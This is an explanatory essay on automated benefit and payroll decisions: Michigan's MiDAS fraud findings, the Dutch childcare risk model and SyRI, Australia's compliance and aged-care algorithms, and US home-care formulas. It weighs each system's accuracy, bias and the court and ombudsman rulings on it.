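Published totals for the people falsely accused range from about 20,000 to 40,000 because they count different things. The lower number matches the 20,965 findings reversed in the first review. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016) reported that the automated system had flagged and penalised about 30,000 people. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) gave 40,000 as the number of residents whose cases were under review. Carr gives the same number as the total wrongly accused, although the agency later upheld some of those findings.

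The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, a report from the business association SBAM, put the number of reversed findings at 43,928. If the people whose findings were reversed had the same average number of cases as everyone else, the reversals affected about 35,000 people.

### The due-process rulings

The constitutional right to due process requires the state to give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking their property. In *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates the state constitution, unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. The agency argued that claimants already had remedies under unemployment law. The majority answered that the claimants were challenging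 how the state had taken their property, which a benefits appeal could not remedy. The vote was 4–3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Two dissenters objected that only the legislature should create a right to damages. The third would have kept an earlier test for when courts may award damages and refused them in this case.

The court took the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them, so it did not rule on whether MiDAS had violated their rights. The state then settled for $20 million. A 2019 ruling in the same case had already excluded people who had lost money before 9 March 2015, because it held that the six-month limit for suing started when the agency first took money.

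The federal case went less well for claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let the due-process claim proceed. It held that, on the facts alleged, any reasonable official would have known it was unlawful to take people's benefits and tax refunds without first giving them notice and a hearing. The trial judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, later refused to let the case proceed as a class action because claimants' notices, the use of averaging and the role of staff differed from case to case. In his *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, he found that the forms did not adequately tell claimants that the agency was accusing them of fraud.

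Only four plaintiffs remained when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency had accused all four of fraud after their benefits ended, and it took money from them only months or years later, after they had a chance to appeal. The court found no earlier case that clearly made this unconstitutional, so it gave two agency supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they break clearly established law. The court did not decide whether the forms themselves violated due process.

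The dissenting judge, Alice Batchelder, argued that the injury occurred when the agency found a person guilty, so notice and a hearing had to come first. Her view fits claimants' experience better, since a right of appeal is little use to someone who has not heard of the decision. The majority thought the complaint about returned mail had some support in earlier cases, but nobody had shown that these two supervisors were responsible for it. The majority also called MiDAS difficult to defend as policy and said a computer program should not make findings that depend on a person's intent.

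### Fraud findings since 2015

The agency's director turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. One of the two supervisors, a lawyer, later testified that the agency had ignored his advice against the fraud logic trees. When the Department of Labor warned the director that September that an automated system may not determine fraud, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal manuals.

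Trained staff now have to investigate and decide each fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The 2017 settlement of another federal lawsuit requires the agency to send fraud decisions by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it can tie to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal is pending. State legislators also wrote human verification into law and shortened the period for searching old claims.

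MiDAS stayed in use. Responding to an audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that it had not yet programmed the system to impose fraud penalties on pandemic benefits. By then the larger failures favoured claimants. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reported more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. The state hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement, which it planned to introduce by 2025.

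## How Dutch risk scores chose whom to investigate

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the share runs from a third for high earners to 96% for low-income families. The benefits office (Toeslagen), formerly part of the tax authority, pays the money in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends.

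For much of the 2010s, the office demanded large repayments from parents who had made small mistakes or none. It wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as deliberate frauds, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a program called the risk classification model to rank applications for childcare benefit and rent benefit, so that staff could check the ones most likely to contain errors. Unlike MiDAS in Michigan, the model did not decide anyone's entitlement.

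### How the model learned

The finance ministry described the model to parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff and data specialists chose most of the indicators in 2013. For childcare benefit, they included:

- the type of childcare and its distance from the family's home
- the family's income and any earlier benefit debts
- whether the parent had a partner, and the number of children
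- how much of the bill the parent paid
- whether the parent had Dutch nationality.

The office trained the model on thousands of applications that staff had already marked as correct or incorrect. The program identified indicator values that occurred more often among the incorrect ones. For example, errors might be more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home. The better an indicator separated correct from incorrect applications, the more it could add to the score. Some values lowered the score. When the office retrained the model, it added newly checked cases, including ones the model had selected and some that staff had picked at random.

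This method depends on the staff's verdicts being right. The ministry acknowledged that the office had wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents, or when they did and the office failed to record them properly. If those cases went back into the training data as incorrect applications, the model would have learned partly to find parents who had trouble with paperwork. Random checks would reduce the model's influence on its own training data, but they would not help if staff made the same mistakes in those checks.

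### From a high score to a letter

Every month, before making payments, the office scored all pending applications and changes from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff generally checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest scores, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority. The number of cases they checked depended on how many staff were free. Between 2014 and 2019 the model selected 26,054 childcare cases, or fewer than 400 a month.

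The staff who checked these cases knew neither the score nor the reason for it. They compared the application with the legal requirements and could phone the parent, write to ask for evidence or invite the parent to an office. During the check, new applicants received nothing, sometimes for several months. People already on benefit kept their old amount but did not get any increase they had asked for.

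Hiding the score from checkers made them less likely to assume the worst about a parent with a score of 0.93, but it also meant they could not tell the parent what had looked wrong. Amnesty reports that parents who asked which information was false or missing often got no answer.

The data protection authority found that staff decided the selected cases, and the ministry's letter shows that selection delayed new payments and increases but not benefits already being paid. Many accounts give the model a larger role. A case summary from the University of Antwerp describes one algorithm that spotted mistakes such as a missing signature, after which the benefit automatically stopped and the office reclaimed past payments. It describes a second whose predictions ended people's benefits without any assessment by officials. Amnesty says selection led immediately to suspended payments.

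Most of the victims probably came to the office's attention in some way other than the risk model. The *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis, counts about 80,000 people selected by the model, of whom some 5,400 later qualified as victims under the compensation scheme. Those 5,400 are roughly a fifth of Bouwmeester's 26,000, although the two counts use different definitions. The office also investigated the customers of childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and checked people simply because they received large amounts.

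There is also little sign that staff were harsher on the people the model selected. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 that came from other checks. Staff had phoned someone about the case in 140 of the model-selected files and 83 of the others. They were somewhat more likely to mark the model-selected cases for future manual checks, but these marks rarely led to new demands for evidence.

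The comparison has limits. The office's own staff read the files, and two outside professors reviewed the method and results, but they did not assess whether any decision was correct. The comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable, and the one for childcare benefit consisted of people with high payments, whom the office also regarded as risky. In the comparison, the office treated the model's cases much like the others, and often treated both badly.

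### One missing signature, one year's benefit

Parents had to pay their share of the childcare bill and have a signed contract with the provider. The office read the law as all or nothing, so a missing signature or an incomplete payment could cost a parent the entire year's benefit.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,500 and the state covers 90%. The parent receives €11,250 and should add €1,250, but she adds only €1,000. If the benefit follows the costs actually paid, she is entitled to 90% of €12,250, which is €11,025, and must repay €225. On the strict reading, she has not met the conditions for any benefit and must repay the full €11,250.

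Amnesty reports that the office automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" for any parent already labelled a fraud who had to repay more than €3,000. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. In the example, a €250 shortfall in the parent's payments would produce a debt well above that threshold, nearly all of it due to the strict reading of the law. Michigan similarly treated an overpayment as evidence of intent. In the official analysis, 3,085 labels of intent or gross negligence followed the Dutch model's childcare selections, while 612 followed its rent selections, which were more than twice as numerous but involved smaller sums.

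The strict reading was hardest on poor families, because they received the most benefit and so had the most to repay. The model also tended to select these families. Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, the ministry found disproportionately many parents with a family income under €20,000, no partner, several children in childcare, many hours of childcare or no Dutch nationality. It attributed this partly to the benefit rules, which give the largest payments to people on low incomes, but it could not rule out bias in the model.

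The model's official purpose was to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts. The ministry conceded that the checks had often caused large debts, because under the strict rules a small error could have severe consequences. Without those rules, the same score and check would have led to a bill for €225.

The courts could have prevented this but for years did not. According to the Antwerp summary, the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, repeatedly upheld the office's refusal to consider proportionality. A parent could therefore appeal, prove that she had paid nearly everything and still lose. The court abandoned the strict reading in October 2019, but the office kept applying it until the end of that year.

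The change also affects what counts as an error. Under the old reading, the parent in the example had no entitlement, so the demand for €11,250 was correct and the model had selected her correctly. An audit that used the same reading would have found no error.

### Nationality as a risk factor

The model's nationality indicator had two values, Dutch and not Dutch. People who held both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but not enough by itself to produce a high one.

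The ministry gave two reasons for including the indicator. One was the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The other was that, in the experience of staff, foreign applicants made more mistakes. The data protection authority documented the indicator's use in childcare benefit from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The indicator remained in the rent benefit model until after April 2019.

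The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality was relevant to entitlement because foreigners had to be living in the country lawfully, but the indicator did not test for that. It treated a Swede registered with a Dutch municipality the same as a person with no right to stay. The authority pointed out that the office could have asked whether an applicant was Dutch, was a registered EU citizen or held a valid residence permit. The office had to justify the distinction and had not done so.

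Amnesty calls the practice racial profiling. This goes further than the data protection authority, which had not found enough evidence of discrimination by race or ethnic origin, partly because the indicator did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That defence fails, since the indicator gave one person a higher score than another only because of nationality.

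Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality. The model did not use second nationalities, but staff used them in searches that no risk score had prompted. When staff suspected organised fraud, they requested data on groups of applicants, including both nationalities where the office had them on file. In 2014, a fraud tip about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led them to request data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The authority judged these searches discriminatory too.

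The Antwerp summary suggests that manual targeting of foreigners made the model biased. This is plausible because the training data came from cases that staff had checked. But the indicator's weight fell over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners. The office removed it from childcare benefit when it no longer helped to predict errors. A 2022 analysis found that another indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect.

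### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags when the base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem, is low.

Suppose that 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
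| Honest | 98,000 | 4,900 | 93,100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,700 | 93,300 |

Of the 6,700 people flagged, 1,800 are guilty, or about 27%. The model wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants, but there are so many honest claimants that this 5% outnumbers all the fraudulent ones. If only 0.5% of claims were fraudulent, just 8% of the people the same model flagged would be guilty.

The flags are still useful, because a flagged claim has a 27% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 2% for a claim picked at random. That justifies spending half an hour on the file or phoning the claimant. If the agency suspends payment instead, it stops the income of 4,900 honest people along with that of 1,800 dishonest ones. For nine in ten flags to be right, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 0.2% of honest claimants, down from 5%.

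A check has to add evidence that the risk score didn't use, such as a payslip or a call to the nursery. If staff only confirm that the claimant resembles earlier suspects, they count the same evidence twice.

### What the Dutch checks found

The official analysis gives these outcomes for the childcare cases that the model selected between 2014 and 2019:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
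| Benefit cut | 6,155 | 24% |
| Benefit unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit raised | 1,813 | 7% |

Staff therefore stopped or cut the benefit in 63% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with the 27% in the example, which counts only fraud. The Dutch model looked for errors of any kind, and under the strict reading of the law, even small errors were grounds for losing the entire benefit.

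Many of the 10,181 stopped benefits also appear to have been default findings. The office's study of the files included 100 stopped childcare benefits that the model had selected. Staff had asked for evidence by letter in 92 of these cases, and in 88 of them received no reply or an incomplete one. They sent a reminder in only six of those 88 cases, although the law required one and allowed the office to stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. Under some of its procedures, the office stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder.

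Some of the parents who did not reply had probably claimed too much or no longer used childcare, and in 1,343 cases the parent ended the benefit during the check. For the rest, an unanswered letter is weak evidence that the model was right. Parents rarely objected, but in the study's sample of model-selected childcare cases, 46 of the 67 who did succeeded at least in part. Parents who object are not typical, but enough of them succeeded that 63% cannot be treated as the model's accuracy.

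In the 7% of cases where staff raised the benefit, the check helped the claimant. The office could have used the same scores to find people who needed help with their applications, and the ministry claims that it moved towards doing so from 2016.

### SyRI and the secret indicators

The Netherlands had a second well-known system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system"), which combined data from several public bodies to look for welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) uses the legislation and its explanatory notes to reconstruct how SyRI worked.

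The public bodies taking part in a project first agreed on a risk model with the social affairs ministry. They sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names and addresses with codes, merged the files and compared them with the model's risk indicators. The bureau re-identified the people in suspicious cases and passed those cases to the ministry, which ran a second analysis and issued "risk notifications" for people it judged worth investigating.

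The state kept the risk models and the method of comparison secret, arguing that fraudsters could otherwise evade them. It published a few examples of indicators, including owning several garages and having owned several vehicles, which together were taken to mean that a person was probably concealing assets. Base rates are a problem here too, since people can own garages for many reasons. Nobody outside the government could check how often the inference was right.

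Civil rights groups and a trade union sued. In February 2020, the district court in The Hague accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the state had told the judges nothing about SyRI's secret parts beyond what was in the explanatory notes. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the ruling depended on the circumstances of this case, so it did not outlaw risk scoring in general.

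### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch cities also built their own models. Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients until 2021 to decide whom to investigate. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' subjective impressions, and the city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations. When the reporters varied the details of invented people, they found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score, though none of these is evidence of fraud. The city suspended the model after its own court of audit criticised it.

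Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, which assessed new welfare applications. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that the city chose a type of model whose workings people could follow. It limited the model to 15 characteristics and left out nationality, age and sex. In tests, the model still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. This gap shrank after the developers reweighted the training cases.

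The city then piloted the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those who needed investigation. Amsterdam dropped the project that November. A correction that works on old cases may fail on new ones because the applicants are different. The city learned this only because it tested the model before adopting it.

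### Scores, hunches and random checks

The benefits office's main argument for risk scoring is that it receives too many applications to check them all by hand, so it has to choose which to check. In the base-rate example, scoring finds more fraud than choosing at random. Checking 6,700 random claims would find about 134 frauds and mean investigating 6,566 honest people, while checking the 6,700 flagged claims finds 1,800 frauds and means investigating 4,900 honest people.

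Staff intuition has a poor record in this affair. Nationality was included in the model partly because of staff experience, and the indicator proved useless for childcare benefit once the model had more training data. The search of all Ghanaian applicants was also a human choice. An agency can at least retrain a model or test it on invented applicants, but the prejudices of individual officials are harder to measure.

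But the numbers in the example are assumptions, and the Dutch evidence does not show that the real model came close to them. The office checked some applications at random, which could have provided a fair comparison, but the official analysis covers only the cases that the model selected. When Amsterdam compared a model with its caseworkers, the model had no clear advantage.

Random checks also spread the burden, which matters when a check can do harm. In the Dutch system, a check could mean months without an increase, a lost letter and a debt for the whole year. A score that sent those checks mainly to single parents on low incomes concentrated the harm on the people least able to bear it, even if it found more errors. If a check had meant only a phone call, it would have mattered little who got it, and a score that found more errors per call would have been worth using. Amnesty adds that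 the office had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud methods, which gave it a reason to prefer large recoveries to correct ones.

By the end of 2024 the office was piloting a new selection model for rent benefit. The office promised to assess the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It also said that staff must always review the selected applications by hand, which they had also done with the old model.

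## Programs that replace a judgement the law requires

Benefit laws often require an official to consider a person's circumstances before deciding. A statute might list the conditions for a penalty and then provide that the official "may" impose it, or it might require care that suits the person's needs. A rules engine needs a fixed result for every combination of recorded facts, so whoever writes the code has to turn "may" into "always", "never" or a longer list of conditions.

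Suppose two job seekers each miss an appointment without a reasonable excuse. One stayed in bed, while the other, who is sleeping in a car, got the time wrong and turned up that afternoon. An official with discretion could penalise the first and let the second off. If the software only records whether there was a reasonable excuse, it records "no" for both and both lose their payments. Every recorded fact is true and the arithmetic is right, so checking the data would not reveal the problem.

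### Australia's change from "must" to "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a system of penalties for job seekers on benefits. They must apply for jobs and attend appointments in return for their payments. Private employment firms set most of these tasks. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the main unemployment benefit was A$715 to A$837 a fortnight for most people, which is below the poverty line.

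A person can get a demerit for missing a task without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether they can meet the requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law said that the official "must" impose these penalties. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

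An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded a failure. The unchanged software then cancelled the payment immediately, so nobody considered whether to cancel it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024.

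An official took part in each of these decisions, unlike in Michigan's automatic fraud findings, but decided only half of what the law required. Some of the 964 people might have lost their payments anyway, but nobody can say how many, because that depends on a judgement that no official made. Payslips could later show the true figure when Robodebt got someone's income wrong, but no record can show what an official would have decided here.

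First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but averaged 16% of people using the employment service. The software may not have caused this gap, since the private firms' earlier decisions helped determine who reached the Penalty Zone. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. An official using the new discretion could have considered these circumstances.

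### Why nobody changed the system

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had prepared the amendment, told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the change was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had not planned to alter any process. In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do and described a meeting about the bill as "critically important". After the meeting, the department repeated that the bill would support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

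The department's policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought policy staff understood the amendment. Nobody considered how the new discretion would affect automatic cancellations.

Quality checks didn't find the problem either. The department tested its software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that these tests also compared the system with the law. Services Australia looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellations were lawful.

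Outside lawyers raised the issue in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September but thought the March draft gave it enough reason to act. By continuing the cancellations, the department made job seekers bear the risk that they were unlawful.

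The system made an average of about 36 of these cancellations a month, and each cost the person four weeks' payment. At that rate, stopping in March instead of July would have cost the government only A$200,000 to A$250,000, even if every person spared had deserved the penalty.

The 2022 law also required the head of the department to issue a framework protecting people who used digital employment services, covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. The framework did not exist more than three years later. The department had postponed it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would match planned government-wide rules. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued a framework and revised it later.

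Australian social security law lets a computer program make decisions and treats them as the department head's own. This rule establishes who legally made a decision, but it doesn't ensure that anyone considered what the law required. In guidance to agencies, the Ombudsman notes that the courts have not clearly decided whether discretion must always be exercised by a person, and advises getting outside legal advice before automating a discretionary decision.

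### How answers become a funding level

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool also limits judgement, but here the law forbids officials from changing the result. Since 1 November 2025, the tool has set how much government-funded care an older person can receive at home under the Support at Home programme. When the programme began, its eight ongoing funding levels ranged from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

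A trained assessor visits or phones the person and asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. This can take up to three hours. The assessor enters the answers, and one algorithm assigns a funding level while another sets the person's priority in the queue. *Aged care single assessment system*, a summary by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts estimated how much support a person who gave particular answers would need.

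Such a tool can only use what the form records in a usable format. As a simplified example, suppose that each answer earns points, that a score of 40 separates two funding levels, and that two women both score 38. One woman's situation is stable. The other's husband, who did all the lifting, had a stroke last week, and no question on the form captures this. The assessor can type it into a notes box, but officials told a Senate hearing that the algorithm does not use the notes. The assessor uses them to write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding, so both women get the same amount.

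The tool combines 11 established questionnaires, and Open Forum argues that their errors compound. If each questionnaire had a 5% chance of misdescribing a person, and the errors were independent, about 43% of people would have at least one wrong result. But many of those errors would not change a person's funding level, and some would cancel out. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use. It also warns that the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would, but does not show that it does.

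### The missing override

Assessors could override the tool during a 2022 trial with actors playing older people, and the health department promised them that power in early guidance. Officials told a Senate hearing, covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, that the government removed the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

Senator David Pocock asked why there was an "assessment delegate", the official who formally makes the decision, if the delegate could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a health department official, answered that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person being assessed. A delegate who thinks the funding is far too low must therefore approve it if the answers are accurate. An auditor checking that decision against the legislation would count it as correct, much as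 one applying the old Dutch childcare rules would have approved a demand to repay a whole year's benefit.

The department received 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The monthly rate rose about tenfold. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the new requests, and Liao lists outcomes for 541 of them:

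| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request found to have no legal standing | 102 |

Among the 224 requests that ended with a decision affirmed or changed, reviewers changed the decision in 59%. That is a high rate, but people who ask for a review are not typical. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for one. The others may have been satisfied, too ill to pursue a review, or unaware that they could.

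The clearest sign of a fault in the tool is its handling of motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, speak and breathe within a few years. The government created a separate priority pathway for these cases in June 2026, after the tool repeatedly rated them as less urgent than they were. A questionnaire about what people can do today probably doesn't measure how fast they are losing those abilities.

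The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases. It lets assessors change what they enter, but the algorithm still sets the funding. This helps if an answer was wrong, but if every answer was right and the result still looks wrong, the assessor can only accept it or enter something untrue. Entering a false answer may get one person the right care, but it makes the records less reliable for anyone trying to improve the formula.

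### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results, and that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. The first was to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a route to review. The second was to make a body responsible for checking such decisions.

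The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The tool applies written rules, not a learned model, so the department could make most of its workings clear by publishing those rules. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a person's result.

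The department and its critics disagree about testing. Liao cites evidence given to the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. Both accounts could be true, because testing the questions doesn't test whether the final formula gives people the right funding. The Ombudsman pointed out that both the tool and the law had changed since the department's trials and consultations.

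The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its escalation pathway. The Ombudsman did not examine how often the tool's results were wrong or whether they made clinical sense.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

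Two American states had already tried similar formulas for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

In Arkansas, nurses used to assess disabled and older people and set their weekly hours of care using professional judgement. From January 2016 the state used an algorithm instead, which sorted people into groups based on about 60 facts about their condition and gave each group a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her allowance cut from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved.

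Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, sued with several others whose hours had fallen by an average of 43%. The litigation showed that a software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for problems caused by diabetes. The software also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. Brant Fries, the academic behind the algorithm, told Lecher that it was meant to share out scarce resources fairly, not to calculate how much care each person needed.

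In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs. When the state consulted the public on its new rules, it had not properly disclosed that a formula would replace the nurses' judgement. The following year, the trial court barred the method until the state adopted it lawfully. These rulings were about procedure, so a state that consulted properly could still have chosen a formula.

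Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state refused to reveal the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. A court ordered the state to disclose it. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Eppink, the formula turned out to be a spreadsheet. The state had based it on past records but discarded about two-thirds of them as incomplete or unreliable.

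In 2015, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court upheld an order against the cuts because the state's notices did not adequately explain them. In 2016, the trial court ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate the constitutional right to due process. It required the state to correct the formula and test it regularly, give people reasons for cuts, set clear standards for appeals, and make sure that people who could not appeal alone had help.

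The Idaho ruling therefore addressed whether the formula was accurate, a question the Arkansas rulings had left open. The courts did not require either state to return to decisions by individual assessors. Australia's constitution has no equivalent due-process guarantee for care funding, and the Ombudsman can recommend changes but not order them.

### Consistency and cost

The Australian health department argues for removing the override on the grounds that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar clinical needs got vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20% to 25% of approved home care packages were at the highest of the four old levels, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. He also cited A$4 billion in unspent package money as a sign that some people had received more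 than they needed.

This is a serious argument. If assessors were generous in one area and strict in another, some people in the strict area went without care they should have had, and few would have known it. Restoring complete discretion would bring that problem back.

Pugh's figures do not separate differences between assessors from differences in need. One area may have had older or sicker applicants than another. Unspent money can mean that a person was allocated too much, or that they could not find a care worker to hire.

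A formula also moves some of the inconsistency to an earlier stage. It gives the same result for the same answers, but assessors still have to choose the answers. They do about 24% of Australian assessments by phone. In Arkansas, one assessor recorded no foot problems for a man because his foot had been amputated. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told Lecher that the same people received wildly different scores at different assessments, even when their condition had not changed. He was arguing for one side, but an agency could easily test his claim by having two assessors separately assess the same few hundred people and comparing the funding levels. If the levels often differed, removing the override would not have made the system consistent.

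Cost is a stronger reason against allowing overrides. Assessors who meet a struggling person will probably raise funding more often than they lower it, and when the budget is limited, more money for one person can mean a longer wait for another. The cost depends on how often assessors use the override. If they moved 5% of people up by one level, and each move cost A$10,000 a year, average spending would rise by A$500 per person a year. To limit this cost, the government could require written reasons and a second signature, and cap the total.

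The department could also learn from the overrides. If one assessor changed far more results than colleagues with similar cases, a manager could investigate. If assessors across the country kept changing results for people with motor neurone disease, the algorithm would be the likely cause. With a record of those changes, the department might have found the problem before the algorithm had repeatedly failed such patients. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results. An override helps only if staff use it in the right cases, but without one the department has no routine record of where staff disagree with the algorithm.

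The opposition's bill to restore the override would let qualified assessors vary a result on clinical grounds. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. The bill passed the Senate, but the governing Labor party then moved to shut down debate on it, as Aged Care Insite (2026) reported.

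The government prefers a narrower remedy, a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. A route for exceptions could be enough if the tool is nearly always right, but the government plans to open it before the independent review has reported.

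## Wages and leave decided by an employer's system

An employer's payroll software works much like a benefit agency's rules engine, but the employer chooses the settings, keeps the records, and saves money whenever the software calculates too little pay or leave.

A worker clocks in with a badge, phone or computer, and a timekeeping program adjusts the recorded times. The program then sorts the hours by pay rate, such as ordinary time or overtime, and payroll software calculates the wages. Leave software may add up the same hours to determine whether the worker is entitled to time off, in which case an hour missing from the time record is left out of both the wage and leave calculations.

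### Rounding and automatic breaks

In *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance* (2017), Tippett, Alexander and Eigen examined 13 common timekeeping programs and argued that their design can encourage employers to underpay workers and make the underpayment seem legitimate. Nextgov's *Digital Time-Tracking Systems Are Draining Worker Pay* (2018) summarises Tippett's study of 330 American court cases. Some employers had rounded clock times to preset intervals or automatically deducted meal breaks, whether or not workers took them. In other cases, managers had reduced the recorded hours themselves. These lawsuits don't measure how common such underpayment is.

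US federal rules let employers round clock-in and clock-out times to the nearest quarter of an hour if the gains and losses even out over time. A worker who clocks in at 6:53 for a 7:00 shift loses seven minutes of paid time, and one who clocks in at 7:07 gains seven. But employers discipline people for arriving late and may require them to arrive early. Jara Willis, a nurse at a Texas hospital, had to be there seven minutes before her shift, so rounding at the start of the day could only reduce her paid time.

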